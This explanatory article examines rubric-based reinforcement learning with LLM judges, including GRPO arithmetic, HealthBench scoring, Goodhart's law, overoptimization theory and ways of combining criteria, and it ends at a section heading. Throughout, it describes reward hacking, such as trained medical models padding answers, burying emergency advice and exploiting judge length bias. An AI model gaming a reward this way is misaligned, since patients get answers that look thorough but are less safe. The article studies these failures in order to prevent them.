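# When a judge's rubric score is the reward: how training can favour detail over safety, and what gated rewards change

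## How a judge's checklist score becomes a training reward

A medical language model trained to score well on checklists gave a user who needed an emergency referral 2,165 characters (roughly 350 words) of other material before advising them to call 911. The case comes from *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026), which compared several ways of turning the same checklist into a reward.

The method behind that answer is rubric-based reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, the model being trained, called the policy, produces answers. Each answer receives a numerical reward, and an algorithm adjusts the policy to make answers with high rewards more likely. In the rubric-based version, a second language model, called the judge, supplies the reward by checking each answer against a rubric, which is a written list of weighted criteria. The approach has spread quickly, and *A Survey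 on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (Shan and Shao, 2026) traces its development from general written principles to rubrics made for a single prompt.

### Why open-ended tasks need a rubric

Reinforcement learning has worked best where a program can check the result, for example by comparing a mathematics answer with the correct value or running code against a test suite. A parent's question about a feverish baby has many good answers, so a program cannot check a reply against an answer key. A reply can also fail on accuracy, relevance or safety while doing well on the other two.

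Developers first filled the gap with reward models, which learn to predict which of two answers people prefer. In *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) point out that these models tend to rely on surface features such as length and formatting, and that they need large numbers of human comparisons. Asking a judge for one overall rating from 1 to 10 takes less work, but the rating doesn't show what earned it. Rubrics already existed for evaluating models in expert fields, and Gunjal and colleagues turned them into a source of reward.

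Models wrote most of the rubrics, working from reference answers. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3-mini each produced 7 to 20 criteria per prompt for about 20,000 medical prompts and a similar number of scientific ones. The best policy trained this way scored up to 31% higher, in relative terms, on a medical benchmark than one trained on a single overall rating. In a smaller comparison on that benchmark, policies trained on model-written rubrics scored 35.9% and those trained on physicians' rubrics scored 34.8%. When the models wrote rubrics without a reference answer, the score was 32.0%.

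### One training step

In each training step, the policy writes several answers to every prompt in a batch. Gunjal and colleagues sampled 16 answers per prompt, while *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* used 8, with 64 prompts per batch and 300 total steps.

The judge then receives the prompt, one answer and the rubric. In the 8-answer experiment its instructions were to mark a criterion as met only if the answer satisfied every part of it, and to return a bare true or false for each criterion, with no explanation. A formula turns these verdicts into one number:

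R = (sum of wᵢsᵢ) / (sum of the positive wᵢ)

Here wᵢ is the weight of criterion i, and sᵢ is 1 if the judge marks the criterion as met and 0 if not. A criterion that describes something harmful has a negative weight, so meeting it subtracts points. An answer that meets every positive criterion and no negative one earns 1, and the experimenters set values below 0 to 0. An answer's coverage is the share of weighted criteria it meets.

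In one version, Gunjal and colleagues gave essential criteria a weight of 1.0, important ones 0.7 and optional ones 0.3. They phrased pitfalls positively ("avoids misinformation") and gave them a weight of 0.9. They also tried giving the judge the whole rubric and asking for a single score, which worked better overall than the weighted sum, but the weighted sum is still the usual choice. It is an additive reward, so a gain on one criterion can make up for a failure on another.

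Next comes the comparison between answers. Most of this work uses group relative policy optimization (GRPO), an algorithm that *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced for mathematical reasoning. Earlier methods trained an additional network, about as large as the policy, to estimate how good an answer to expect. GRPO uses the group's own average for that purpose. Each answer gets an advantage:

advantage = (the answer's reward − the group's average reward) / the group's standard deviation

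The algorithm then makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and answers with a negative advantage less likely, within a limit on how far a single update can go. When each answer gets a single reward, every token (a word or piece of a word) in it gets the same advantage. If one good sentence raises an answer's reward above the group average, the update also reinforces the padding around that sentence.

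A real rubric makes the arithmetic concrete. One training prompt in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* comes from a person with neck and abdominal pain after a car accident, and its 32 criteria carry 233 points in total. Listing concrete urgent warning signs earns 10 points. Stating that the pain followed a car accident, which the user has just said, earns 8, and describing whiplash or muscle strain as common injuries earns 7. Suppose that four sampled answers each collect 100 points on the other 29 criteria and differ only on these:

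| Answer | Warning signs (10) | Restates the accident (8) | Describes whiplash (7) | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | yes | no | no | 0.47 | +0.32 |
| B | no | yes | yes | 0.49 | +1.25 |
| C | no | no | no | 0.43 | −1.53 |
| D | no | yes | no | 0.46 | −0.05 |

Training reinforces answer B far more strongly than answer A, even though only A lists the warning signs. Their rewards differ by about 0.02, but training divides that difference by the standard deviation, which is also small here, so the effect on what the policy learns is large.

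If all the answers in a group earn the same reward, the policy learns nothing from them. Each reward equals the group average, so every advantage is zero and the policy isn't updated. *Reward-Adaptive Co-Evolution of Policy and Rubric* (2026) notes that this happens "no matter how high that score is". The training system *DAPO* (2025) avoids this in tasks with right answers by sampling extra prompts and discarding those where the policy's answers are all correct or all wrong.

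In rubric training, the same cancellation affects individual criteria. *RuACT* (2026) tracked 122,768 prompt-criterion pairs while a small model, Qwen3-4B, trained on medical questions. In 25.19% of the pairs no sampled answer met the criterion, and in 35.69% every answer did, so about three fifths of the pairs contributed nothing to the comparison between answers. Giving a criterion more weight does not help in these cases, because a score that is the same for every answer cancels whatever its size. If none of the eight answers tells a patient to seek urgent care, the criterion that requires this advice has no effect on that training step.

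Such gaps don't necessarily mean that the policy lacks the ability. Before training, sampling 64 more answers per prompt produced one that met the criterion for only 21% of the criteria that the first eight answers had all missed. In 100 such cases, writing the missed criterion into the prompt raised the share of answers that met it from 1.13% to 91.25%. The model could give the advice when asked but seldom did otherwise, and GRPO can only reinforce behaviour that appears in the sampled answers.

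Many set-ups also penalise the policy for moving away from a reference model, usually a copy of the policy from before this stage of training. The penalty uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the policy's probabilities for each next token have moved from the reference model's. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that GRPO includes this penalty directly in the training objective; older methods usually subtracted it from the reward. *DeepSeekMath* multiplied it by a coefficient of 0.04. The penalty is meant to keep the policy from drifting into strange text that happens to score well, but it also restrains useful changes. In the clinical experiment behind the 911 example, it restored better answers only when it was strong enough to largely stop the learning.

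### HealthBench

Much of the evidence on rubric rewards comes from medicine, and much of that from one dataset, HealthBench. Released by OpenAI in 2025, it contains 5,000 conversations between a model and either a member of the public or a health professional, each ending with a message that the tested model must answer. According to *Medmarks* (2026), a suite of medical benchmarks that includes HealthBench, 262 physicians from 60 countries wrote its 48,562 criteria. *ClinConsensus* (2026), a Chinese counterpart, reports that HealthBench has a median of 11 criteria per conversation and that models generated most of the conversations.

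Each criterion is worth between −10 and +10 points. A judge decides whether the answer meets each one, and the score is the points earned divided by the positive points available, much as in the training formula. *Safety-Preserving Medical LLM Fine-Tuning via Bilevel Data Selection* (2026) notes that under this protocol a single conversation can score below zero, and every conversation counts equally in the average, however many criteria it has.

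*OpenAI's HealthBench in Action* (Ravichandran, Kumar and colleagues, 2025) gives two examples that show how much a score depends on the way physicians wrote the rubric. In the first, a clinician reports that a hemophilia patient is still bleeding into a joint and losing blood pressure. An answer earns 10 points for calling for help within the first one or two sentences, 7 for mentioning fluids and 8 for giving a specific dose of clotting factor. It loses 10 if it fails to direct the user to emergency help. An answer that earns only the points for fluids and never calls for help therefore scores −3 out of 25. In the second example, a patient with drug-resistant tuberculosis is running short of oxygen. The rubric gives 5 points for an early, clear emergency referral and 5 for a relevant answer that does not ask for needless context. A relevant answer with no such referral still gets half marks,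 because the rubric has no penalty for leaving it out.

HealthBench has two subsets that researchers often report separately. The hard subset holds 1,000 conversations on which leading models did poorly when it was released. The consensus subset holds 3,671 conversations and uses 34 criteria, validated by several physicians, for critical behavior such as emergency referrals. One criterion penalizes a referral so wordy or indirect that it could distract the user from seeking care. This makes the consensus criteria useful for checking policies trained on other rubrics.

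### Goodhart's law and reward hacking

In a 1975 article on British monetary policy, the economist Charles Goodhart observed that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once someone uses it for control. For instance, a central bank might find that some measure of money tracks spending, but when it restricts that kind of money, financial institutions can create new assets that the measure doesn't count. The familiar wording of Goodhart's law, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", comes from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern, who published it in 1997.

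Rubric scores rely on the fact that, among ordinary answers, one that covers more of what physicians listed is often better, because a writer who understands the case will cover the essentials and put them in a sensible order. But training favours any change that raises coverage, including changes that have nothing to do with understanding the case.

The rubric score is therefore a proxy reward. Training raises it in place of the goal, which nobody can measure directly. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave the first formal definition of reward hacking, which occurs when optimizing an imperfect proxy leads to poor performance on the true reward. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) adds a threshold for poor performance: a policy is reward hacking if it earns less true reward than the policy from which training began. Work on rubrics generally uses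 the term more broadly, for any case in which the proxy reward rises while performance on the goal stays the same or gets worse.

Researchers cannot measure the true reward directly, so they estimate it with tools such as a held-out judge, which evaluates the policy but never trains it, or a set of criteria the policy never trained on. These are also proxies, but training has not directly optimized the policy against them.

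### Where the score and the goal part

A judge can misread a criterion, for example by marking it as met when the answer supplies only one of the two things it asks for. *MetaRubric* (2026) traces how such an error affects GRPO training. When a generic statement earns the same credit as the required action, an answer that omits the action can match or beat the reward of one that includes it, and the update then favors the incomplete answer at least as much. Repeated over many groups, the error can teach the policy to write generic statements.

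The survey *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) notes that a rubric missing an important requirement can yield a misleading reward even when the judge's written feedback is fluent. Many criteria are presence-based, meaning an answer meets them by including a fact, a disclaimer or a format. If a criterion requires only that the answer advise calling 911, even a perfectly accurate judge must mark it as met whether the advice appears in the opening line or at character 2,165. The hemophilia rubric avoids this problem by requiring the advice within the first two sentences.

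The formula can combine the judge's verdicts badly even when they are all correct. In the car accident example, the judge made no mistake and the rubric asked for urgent warning signs, but the 15 points for a restatement and a common injury outweighed the 10 points for the warnings. *ClinConsensus* calls HealthBench's scoring "compensatory" for this reason, and its own main score gives no credit to answers below a set level of coverage.

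To tell these faults apart, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) make two comparisons in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*. The first keeps the answers and the rubric fixed and adds a panel of three stronger judges. If the training judge gives credit that the whole panel refuses, the judging is probably at fault. In the second, strong judges compare answers from the trained and untrained models without a rubric. If they prefer the untrained model's answers, but equally strong judges using the rubric prefer the trained model's, better judging will not resolve the disagreement.

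Such a split does not show whether the rubric left something out or the formula gave too much credit for what the rubric included. Mahmoud and colleagues attribute the split in their results to failures that the rubric did not mention. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* disputes that this is the full explanation, because changing only the rule for combining the criteria, and not their wording, partly brings back appropriate answers.

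## Theory: why a rising score stops tracking the goal, and what multiplying scores changes

A proxy reward is completely safe to raise only if raising it can never lower the true reward. Skalse and colleagues call the two rewards hackable if they rank at least one pair of policies in opposite orders, because training could then move from the better policy to the worse one while the proxy score rises. Otherwise, the rewards are unhackable.

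Their example is a robot that cleans some of the three rooms in a house, each worth 1 point to the owner. A proxy that gives a point each for the attic and the bedroom but none for the kitchen is unhackable, since it never scores a plan higher than one the owner likes better. A proxy that gives a point only for the attic is hackable, because it scores a clean attic above a clean bedroom and kitchen, which the owner values twice as much. Wrong weights can also make a proxy hackable. If the attic, bedroom and kitchen are worth 1, 1.5 and 3 points to the owner and the proxy gives 1 point for each, the robot scores higher for cleaning the attic and bedroom than for cleaning the kitchen, which the owner would prefer.

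An equal-weight rubric can fail in this way too. Suppose emergency advice is worth more to a patient than five ordinary details. An answer with the advice and three details is then better than one with eight details and no advice. But the first answer meets four criteria and the second meets eight, so the unsafe answer scores higher.

For any finite list of policies that don't all behave alike, there is always an unhackable proxy that doesn't match the true reward's ranking exactly. But a language model can shift its probabilities by arbitrarily small amounts, so its possible policies don't form a finite list. Skalse and colleagues proved that, over the full range of such policies, an unhackable proxy must rank every policy exactly as the true reward does, unless one of the two rewards is the same for all policies.

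Suppose the two rewards are unhackable and a policy may choose at random between whole strategies. Mixing a policy that is best under both rewards with one that is worst under both can produce every level of reward in between. Any other policy therefore has the same proxy reward as some mixture and the same true reward as some mixture, possibly a different one. If, for example, its proxy reward equals that of a mixture with 60% of the best policy, and its true reward equals that of a mixture with 40%, then the 50% mixture has a lower proxy reward than this policy but a higher true reward, which makes the pair hackable. The two proportions must therefore be equal for every policy, so both rewards rank all policies in the same order.

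The theorem covers finite environments and uses a strict definition, which counts a pair of reward functions as hackable even if their only disagreements involve policies that training would never reach. Almost every rubric is hackable by this definition, so the theorem cannot separate good rubrics from bad ones. Skalse and colleagues stress that a hackable reward is far from certain to be hacked, and *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) adds that hackability does not tell us whether the trained policy is good or bad. The definition in *Correlated Proxies* is less strict because it counts only results worse than the starting policy. As *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) notes, it also considers only proxies that correlate with the true reward.

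*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2021) reaches a more specific conclusion from stronger assumptions. In its model, people value several attributes, the proxy counts only some of them, and raising one attribute takes resources from another. If optimization settles at a fixed point, it drives every uncounted attribute to its minimum. Rubrics often don't count brevity or clear ordering. The model fits a written answer to the extent that adding detail crowds out these qualities.

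### Why the true reward rises before it falls

Training on a hackable proxy can still improve a policy a lot early on. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Hayman and colleagues, 2024) explains this geometrically. It represents each policy as a point whose coordinates record how often the policy takes each action in each situation. The possible policies fill a many-sided solid, and a reward is a direction in that space. Training moves the point in the direction of the proxy, so the true reward also rises if the angle between the two rewards is less than 90 degrees.

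Eventually the point reaches a face of the solid, where the policy has stopped taking some action and so cannot take it any less. The point then moves along the face in whichever direction still raises the proxy, which may lower the true reward. Each new face changes the direction again, and the true reward may start to fall. The critical point is the one after which further optimization lowers the true reward. A fall is more likely with more optimization or a larger angle between the two rewards.

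Karwowski and colleagues tested this on grid worlds, random environments and tree-shaped ones, with randomly drawn pairs of rewards. The true reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of the experiments. They also derived a stopping rule. Given an upper limit on the angle, training should stop once the proxy reward gained per unit of movement drops below a threshold set by the sine of that limit. The rule prevented a fall in every test, but stopping early lost between 10% and 44% of the reward on average, depending on the environment. If the true angle is larger than the assumed limit, the rule no longer guarantees that the true reward won't fall. The largest of the random environments had 512 states, far fewer than the number of possible answers to a medical question.

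Language models had already shown the same rise and fall. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, avoided the cost of human ratings by letting a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters stand in for the true reward. They trained smaller proxy models on its preferences, then optimized GPT-3 models against the proxies and tracked the gold score. They measured how far a policy had moved by d, the square root of its KL divergence from the starting policy, and fitted one curve for each method:

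Best-of-n sampling: true reward = d(a − b d)

Reinforcement learning: true reward = d(a − b log d)

Best-of-n sampling involves no training. It generates n answers from the model and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. In both formulas, the starting policy has a true reward of 0, a governs the initial gain, and b governs how quickly the proxy's errors reduce that gain. For best-of-n, true reward peaks at d = a/2b, half the distance at which it returns to 0. For reinforcement learning, it peaks at about 37% of the corresponding distance.

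Larger proxy models had a smaller b, so the true reward started to fall later. A larger policy started out better, but its true reward peaked at almost the same KL divergence. Gao and colleagues fitted the best-of-n formula to samples of up to 1,000 answers, and its predictions held for samples of up to 60,000.

Gao and colleagues attribute the fall in true reward mainly to answers unlike those the proxy was trained on. For example, if longer answers were always better in the training data, the proxy may learn to score longer answers higher without limit, and optimization then pushes answers past the point where extra length helps. They had seen this in other experiments, where optimized policies wrote very long answers even when a short one would have been better. Noise alone would not explain the fall. If the proxy were the true reward plus independent, well-behaved noise, the true reward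 would rise more slowly than the proxy but never drop.

These results come from one set-up with GPT-3 models. The gold model was a substitute for human judgment, so the curves don't measure any gap between what raters choose and what people want. The reinforcement learning formula also does not hold very close to the starting point. Even so, *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the same curve fits methods that learn from preferences without a separate reward model. Correcting for length in those methods changed the trade-off but did not stop the decline, and may have made it worse.

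The amount of preference data limits how much optimization can achieve. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, proved an upper bound on the gain in true reward:

gain ≤ σ √(2 min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

Here σ is the spread of true rewards among answers, K is the permitted KL divergence, M is the number of comparisons behind the proxy, and p is the share of all possible answers that suit a given prompt. Once K exceeds the logarithm, letting the policy move further brings no more gain. Ten times as much data raises that limit by only about 2.3. The proof assumes that the true rewards of different answers are independent and follow a bell curve. In experiments with 600 to 300,000 comparisons, the square root of log M fitted the peak true reward very closely for the smallest proxy, although log M fitted almost as well. Aouad and colleagues tested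 best-of-n and a reweighting of sampled answers, and left policy training and human preferences to later work.

The usual protection is a KL penalty, but in Gao and colleagues' experiments it only acted like stopping training early: the policy moved less, and at any given distance from the starting model its true reward was the same as without the penalty. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, showed that the outcome depends on how often the proxy makes huge errors. If such errors are rare enough, loosening the penalty can bring large true gains. If they are not, meaning the errors are heavy-tailed, some policies earn an arbitrarily high proxy reward while being no more useful than the starting model. A rubric score between 0 and 1 can't produce unlimited errors, so this failure doesn't apply to it, but it can still rank an unsafe answer above a safe one.

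### Errors among the highest-scoring answers

Optimization concentrates on answers that already score well, so errors there matter most. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Chasing the Tail*, worked this out for a policy that has reached the best possible balance between proxy reward and KL penalty. They scale the true quality r of the starting policy's answers so that it is spread evenly from 0 to 1, and they write the proxy as a function f(r) with the same spread. The expected true quality after training is then

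∫₀¹ f⁻¹(u) e^(u/β) du / [β(e^(1/β) − 1)]

where u is the proxy score, f⁻¹(u) is the true quality of an answer with that score, and β is the strength of the penalty. The exponential term gives high-scoring answers more influence. With β = 0.2, an answer at the top of the proxy's scale counts about 148 times as much as one at the bottom.

Suppose a proxy ranks the worse half of answers correctly but reverses the order of the better half. It gives its highest score to an answer of median quality. As the penalty weakens, the policy's win rate against its starting version first rises above 50% and then falls back towards 50%. If the proxy instead reverses the order of the worse half and ranks the better half correctly, strong optimization still finds the best answers.

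The theorem assumes that the proxy score depends only on true quality, so two equally good answers always get the same score, even if one is padded. It therefore can't describe a policy that learns to pad. It also describes the ideal end point of training, not the path GRPO takes to get there.

Zhang and colleagues found that rubrics were least accurate on stronger answers, where accuracy matters most under the theorem. They compared rubric scores with the preferences of GPT-4.1, which had also written the rubrics. The preferred answer scored higher under the original rubrics in 66.2% of pairs from a weaker model and 40.3% of pairs from a stronger one. Ties counted as errors, so 40.3% is not necessarily worse than guessing. Many good answers probably tied because they met the same criteria. In one medical case, two strong answers tied until the rubric gained a criterion requiring urgent imaging.

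Adding criteria that separate excellent answers raised accuracy on the stronger model's pairs to 49.2%. Policies trained with the original rubrics peaked early and then declined quickly, while those trained with rubrics refined using varied, high-quality answers maintained their performance much longer. Zhang and colleagues kept the weighted sum throughout for simplicity, but they state that it is not optimal and leave better ways of combining criteria to future work.

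### Adding and multiplying the same verdicts

The rule for combining scores can favour an unsafe answer even when the judge makes no mistakes. Suppose a rubric has one safety criterion, advising emergency care, and nine detail criteria, all of equal weight. Answer A meets the safety criterion and three of the details. Answer B fails the safety criterion but meets eight of the details. Adding up the criteria met and dividing by ten gives A 4/10 = 0.4 and B 8/10 = 0.8. Multiplying the safety verdict, which is 0 or 1, by the share of details met gives A 1 × 3/9 = 0.33 and B 0 × 8/9 = 0.

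Now suppose that the policy meets the safety criterion in 20% of its answers and each detail in 90%, all independently. Its average reward is (0.2 + 9 × 0.9)/10 = 0.83 under the sum and 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.18 under the product. The marginal pay for a criterion is the rate at which this average grows as the policy becomes more likely to meet it:

| | Safety criterion | Each detail |
|---|---|---|
| Sum | 1/10 = 0.1 | 1/10 = 0.1 |
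| Product | 0.9 | 0.2/9 ≈ 0.022 |

Multiplying the scores rewards safety about 40 times as much as one more detail. If the scores are added, perfecting all nine details would raise the average reward by 0.09, slightly more than the 0.08 from making every answer safe. If they are multiplied, making every answer safe would add 0.72 and perfecting the details would add 0.02.

The sum and the product both give their highest score to an answer that meets all ten criteria, but they score partly successful answers differently. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) shows that a bad answer can hold training back even when its proxy reward is below that of the best answer. If it scores above the policy's current average, the policy may move towards it and stall there. In the example, an unsafe answer with all nine details scores 0.9 under the sum, above the average of 0.83, but 0 under the product.

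How much the product favours safety depends on the policy. Once 95% of answers are safe, each detail adds about 0.106 to the reward, slightly more than it did under the sum. Multiplication therefore doesn't discourage long answers that pass the gate. If the gate checks only whether the emergency advice is present, an answer can also pass when that advice is hard to find. An answer that gives only the emergency advice gets a reward of 0 because its detail score is 0.

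The independence assumption also matters, because when the scores are multiplied, the reward for safety equals the average share of details that safe answers include. If safe answers tend to be short and include only half of the details, that reward falls from 0.9 to 0.5.

### What a gate costs

When every answer in a group fails the gate, they all earn 0, so GRPO has no differences in reward to learn from and the group doesn't update the policy. If each answer passes with probability p, all the answers in a group of eight fail with probability (1 − p)⁸. That is 0.17 when answers pass 20% of the time and 0.85 when they pass 2% of the time, and it exceeds one half once the pass rate drops below about 8%. The same calculation applies to pass-or-fail rewards in tasks with right answers, where *SFT Overtraining Predicts Rank Inversion via Entropy Collapse Under RLVR* (2026) reports that 85% of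 groups carried no signal at the worst point of training.

The sum would still produce an update in those groups, but only about the details, since the safety criterion cancels out. With the gate, training loses a chance to improve the details of unsafe answers, which matters if those details reflect medical knowledge that the policy will later need. *Rubric-Grounded RL* (2026) makes this case for sums, arguing that most answers are imperfect early in training and that partial credit can still separate bad answers from nearly complete ones.

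Sampling more answers would help, but at a 2% pass rate it would take nearly 90 per prompt to bring the chance of getting no passing answers back down to 0.17.

When exactly one of the eight answers passes and has at least one detail, its advantage is √7, or about 2.65. The number of details makes no difference, because GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation and the reward cancels. At a 2% pass rate, about 93% of the groups that contain a passing answer contain only one. At that stage, the policy learns almost entirely to pass the gate, and the number of details starts to matter only when passing answers are common enough that groups often contain more than one.

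The other drawback is that a mistake at the gate affects the whole reward. A wrong verdict on safety changes B's score by 0.1 under the sum and by 0.89 under the product. *Rubric-Grounded RL* also points out that averaging makes the judge's errors on different criteria partly cancel, if those errors are independent and the weights are equal.

Suppose the judge passes truly safe answers 95% of the time and wrongly passes B with probability f. The expected rewards are

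A: 0.95 × 3/9 = 0.317

B: f × 8/9

B overtakes A when f is more than 0.95 × 3/8, or about 36%. If the scores were added instead, B would win even with a perfect judge. The tolerable error depends on how much detail each answer contains. If the safe answer had only one detail, the limit would fall to about 12%, and if both answers had eight, it would be 95%. A gate is therefore least reliable when a short safe answer competes with a long unsafe one, which is the case it is meant to handle.

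*Rate or Fate?* (2026) describes judge errors with the same two rates and combines them in Youden's index, the share of good answers passed minus the share of bad answers passed. A judge that guesses has an index of 0. The index is still about 0.59 when B overtakes A, so a judge can be much better than chance and still favor B.

Random errors may matter less than this suggests. *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) trained models on code with a judge that made errors at set rates. The peak test score was 0.892 when the judge got 5% of good and 5% of bad solutions wrong, and 0.878 when the error rate for bad solutions rose to 50%. With 50% errors on both, it was 0.781. These are mostly single runs, and the paper warns against drawing a general rule about which kind of error is worse. Errors that the policy can learn to cause are a more serious problem for a gate. If some vague phrase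 about seeking care fools the judge, training will make that phrase more common, and f will rise.

### Other ways to combine the scores

The simplest alternative is to keep the sum and give safety more weight. In the ten-criterion example, a safety weight above 5 puts A ahead of B, and a weight above 9 puts every safe answer ahead of every unsafe one. Real rubrics would need extreme weights. The warning-sign criterion in the car accident rubric would need more than 223 points, instead of 10, to outweigh everything else.

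The table compares several rules on A, B and an answer that contains only the emergency advice. The last column shows whether unsafe answers can still get different scores under each rule, and so whether a group with no safe answer can produce an update.

| Rule | A | B | Advice only | Distinguishes unsafe answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal-weight sum | 0.40 | 0.80 | 0.10 | yes |
| Sum with safety weighted 10 | 0.68 | 0.42 | 0.53 | yes |
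| Safety × share of details | 0.33 | 0 | 0 | no |
| Minimum of safety and share of details | 0.33 | 0 | 0 | no |
| Sum, set to 0 if safety fails | 0.40 | 0 | 0.10 | no |
| 1 if all ten criteria hold, otherwise 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | no |
| Share of details + λ × safety, with λ = 1 | 1.33 | 0.89 | 1.00 | yes |

With a yes-or-no safety verdict, the minimum and the product are identical. They differ when the judge gives graded scores. If safety scores 0.5 and details score 0.8, the minimum is 0.5, and improving the details doesn't raise it because only the lower score counts. The product is 0.4, and it still rises when the details improve.

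With a hard threshold on the safety criterion, an answer that gives only the advice still earns some reward. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) uses a version of this rule, labelling some criteria essential and setting the whole weighted sum to 0 if any of them scores below 0.5, or if two or more are only partly met. A separate check sets the reward to 0 for faults such as repetition loops. The threshold has to apply to the safety criterion, because a rule that gave no credit below 50% total coverage would reject A and accept B.

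Requiring all ten criteria is far stricter than gating on one. The example policy would meet them all in about 8% of its answers, and just over half of its groups of answers would contain none that did. A middle option is to combine a few related criteria and reward them only if all of them hold, which is the conjunctive grouping in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*. *Mitigating False Credit Propagation* (2026) instead builds a graph of how the criteria depend on each other and uses it to adjust the credit for each one.

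A constrained objective treats safety as a limit to respect instead of a score to trade. Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023), in *Safe RLHF*, trained one model to predict how helpful an answer is and another to predict its cost in harm, using separate human labels. Their original aim was to maximize helpfulness while keeping the cost of every answer at or below zero. Since they could not readily enforce this for every possible answer, they limited the average cost instead:

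maximize E[helpfulness] subject to E[cost] + d ≤ 0

In this formula, d is a safety margin, unrelated to the distance in the earlier curves. Training turns the limit into a penalty with weight λ, which rises while the policy breaks the limit and falls when it complies. The policy is therefore still maximizing a sum at any moment, but the safety weight adjusts during training. In the ten-criterion example, A scores higher than B once λ exceeds about 0.56.

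Unsafe answers still receive different scores, so this method avoids the empty groups of a hard gate, but it guarantees less. An average limit allows very safe answers to some prompts to offset a harmful answer to another, so compensation can now happen between patients instead of between criteria. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) points out that Safe RLHF also gives no formal guarantee of how likely the trained model is to meet even the average limit. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) describes later methods that replace this limit with a high-confidence guarantee or a condition on the whole distribution of costs. Any of these methods would need a cost that counts missing advice as well as harmful content.

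It is also possible to keep adding scores and make the sum behave like a logical AND. Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, start with reward models for separate properties, such as helpfulness and harmlessness. They call an answer good on a property if people would prefer it to a reference answer, and transform each reward r into

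u = log σ(r − r_ref)

where r_ref is the reward of the reference answer and σ is the sigmoid function, which turns the difference into the probability that the answer is good. Adding logarithms is the same as multiplying probabilities, so the sum of the transformed rewards is the logarithm of the probability that the answer is good on every property. This holds if judgments on the different properties are independent for a given answer.

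In the paper's example, one answer has a 0.9 chance of being good on each of two properties, while another has chances of 0.45 and 0.99. Their raw rewards have the same total, but after the transformation, training favors the balanced answer by a factor of about 1.8. The transformation should also weaken the incentive to keep improving an answer that is already better than the reference. Going from a 0.99 to a 0.999 chance of beating the reference makes an answer about 10 times as likely under raw rewards, but only 1.01 times as likely under transformed ones.

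However, the same rule would make things worse if it were applied to each criterion of a rubric separately. Suppose the judge gives a probability of 0.98 to every criterion an answer meets and 0.02 to every one it misses. A misses six criteria and B misses two, so the sum of logarithms is about −23.6 for A and −8.0 for B. An AND across all ten criteria penalises a missing detail as heavily as missing emergency advice. To rank A above B, the designer has to combine the details into one score first and then combine that score with the safety score.

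Graded probabilities could also solve the problem of empty groups, since two unsafe answers would seldom get the same score. But *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* (2026) finds that a confident judge's probabilities cluster near 0 and 1, so they act much like yes-or-no verdicts. It also shows that criteria with equal weights can affect the reward unequally, because the judge separates met from unmet more sharply on some criteria than on others.

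## Tests of judges without training: do they pay for length or for coverage?

A policy can learn to write longer answers for two reasons. The judge may give credit for extra text that adds nothing, or it may score each criterion accurately and longer answers may meet more criteria. A better judge would fix the first problem but not the second, which comes from the rubric and the scoring formula. To separate the two causes, researchers have given judges fixed sets of answers and compared the scores, without training a policy.

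### Judges without question-specific criteria

Soumik (2026), in *Judging the Judges*, built pairs of answers that separate length from completeness. In 50 pairs, one answer was about 2.8 times as long as the other but added no new facts. In another 25, one was a full answer and the other was the same answer cut to roughly 40% of its length, so the longer one was more complete. Five judges compared the answers in each pair, using a minimal prompt that listed no criteria.

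Llama 3.3-70B favoured the padded answer over the plain one by 44 percentage points. The margin was 40 points for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 24 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. GPT-4o was close to neutral, and Claude Sonnet 4 favoured the shorter answer by 12 points. All five judges picked the complete answer in at least 88% of the pairs where the other answer had been cut, so a judge can identify the complete answer and still favour padding. Soumik also tried several remedies, including asking the judge to score five general qualities or to reason step by step, but none reduced the preference for length in every judge.

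*PRIMEAPE* (2026), a multilingual benchmark, compares judges with human annotators. When the annotators called two answers equal and the judge did not, the judge picked the longer one 68.7% of the time. This rate ranged from 53.6% in Yoruba to 79.4% in Spanish. People often prefer longer answers too, so the benchmark measures how far each judge's preference exceeds theirs. The excess was largest for GPT-4o-mini, at 11.3 percentage points, while two small models favoured longer answers slightly less than people did.

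*Reliability without Validity* (2026) found almost no length bias in 21 judges tested on MT-Bench, a set of general questions with human preference labels. Every judge's bias was below 0.011, and GPT-4o-mini again had the largest, at 0.010. The paper warns against generalising from this result because the tests used one set of grading instructions and one way of measuring length. The three studies also use different scales. Soumik's padded pairs differ in little except length, so they may expose a preference that matters less when one answer is clearly better.

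In *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026) had eight models answer 620 medical questions from practising physicians and then rank all eight answers to each question. Answers twice as long ranked 1.31 places better on average, after controlling for the question, the judge, the model that wrote the answer and the order of presentation. The judges' rubric named only five broad qualities, such as accuracy and completeness. The judges also ranked the answers to 100 of the questions without the rubric, and the two sets of rankings agreed on 91.5% of pairs of answers.

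The longer answers may have deserved their ranks, since physicians had not finished reviewing them. An experiment by Alvarez-Arenas and colleagues, which Ansari and colleagues cite, gives a more direct sign of a preference for length. Long medical answers still scored highly when the experimenters paired them with unrelated questions.

### When length stands in for coverage

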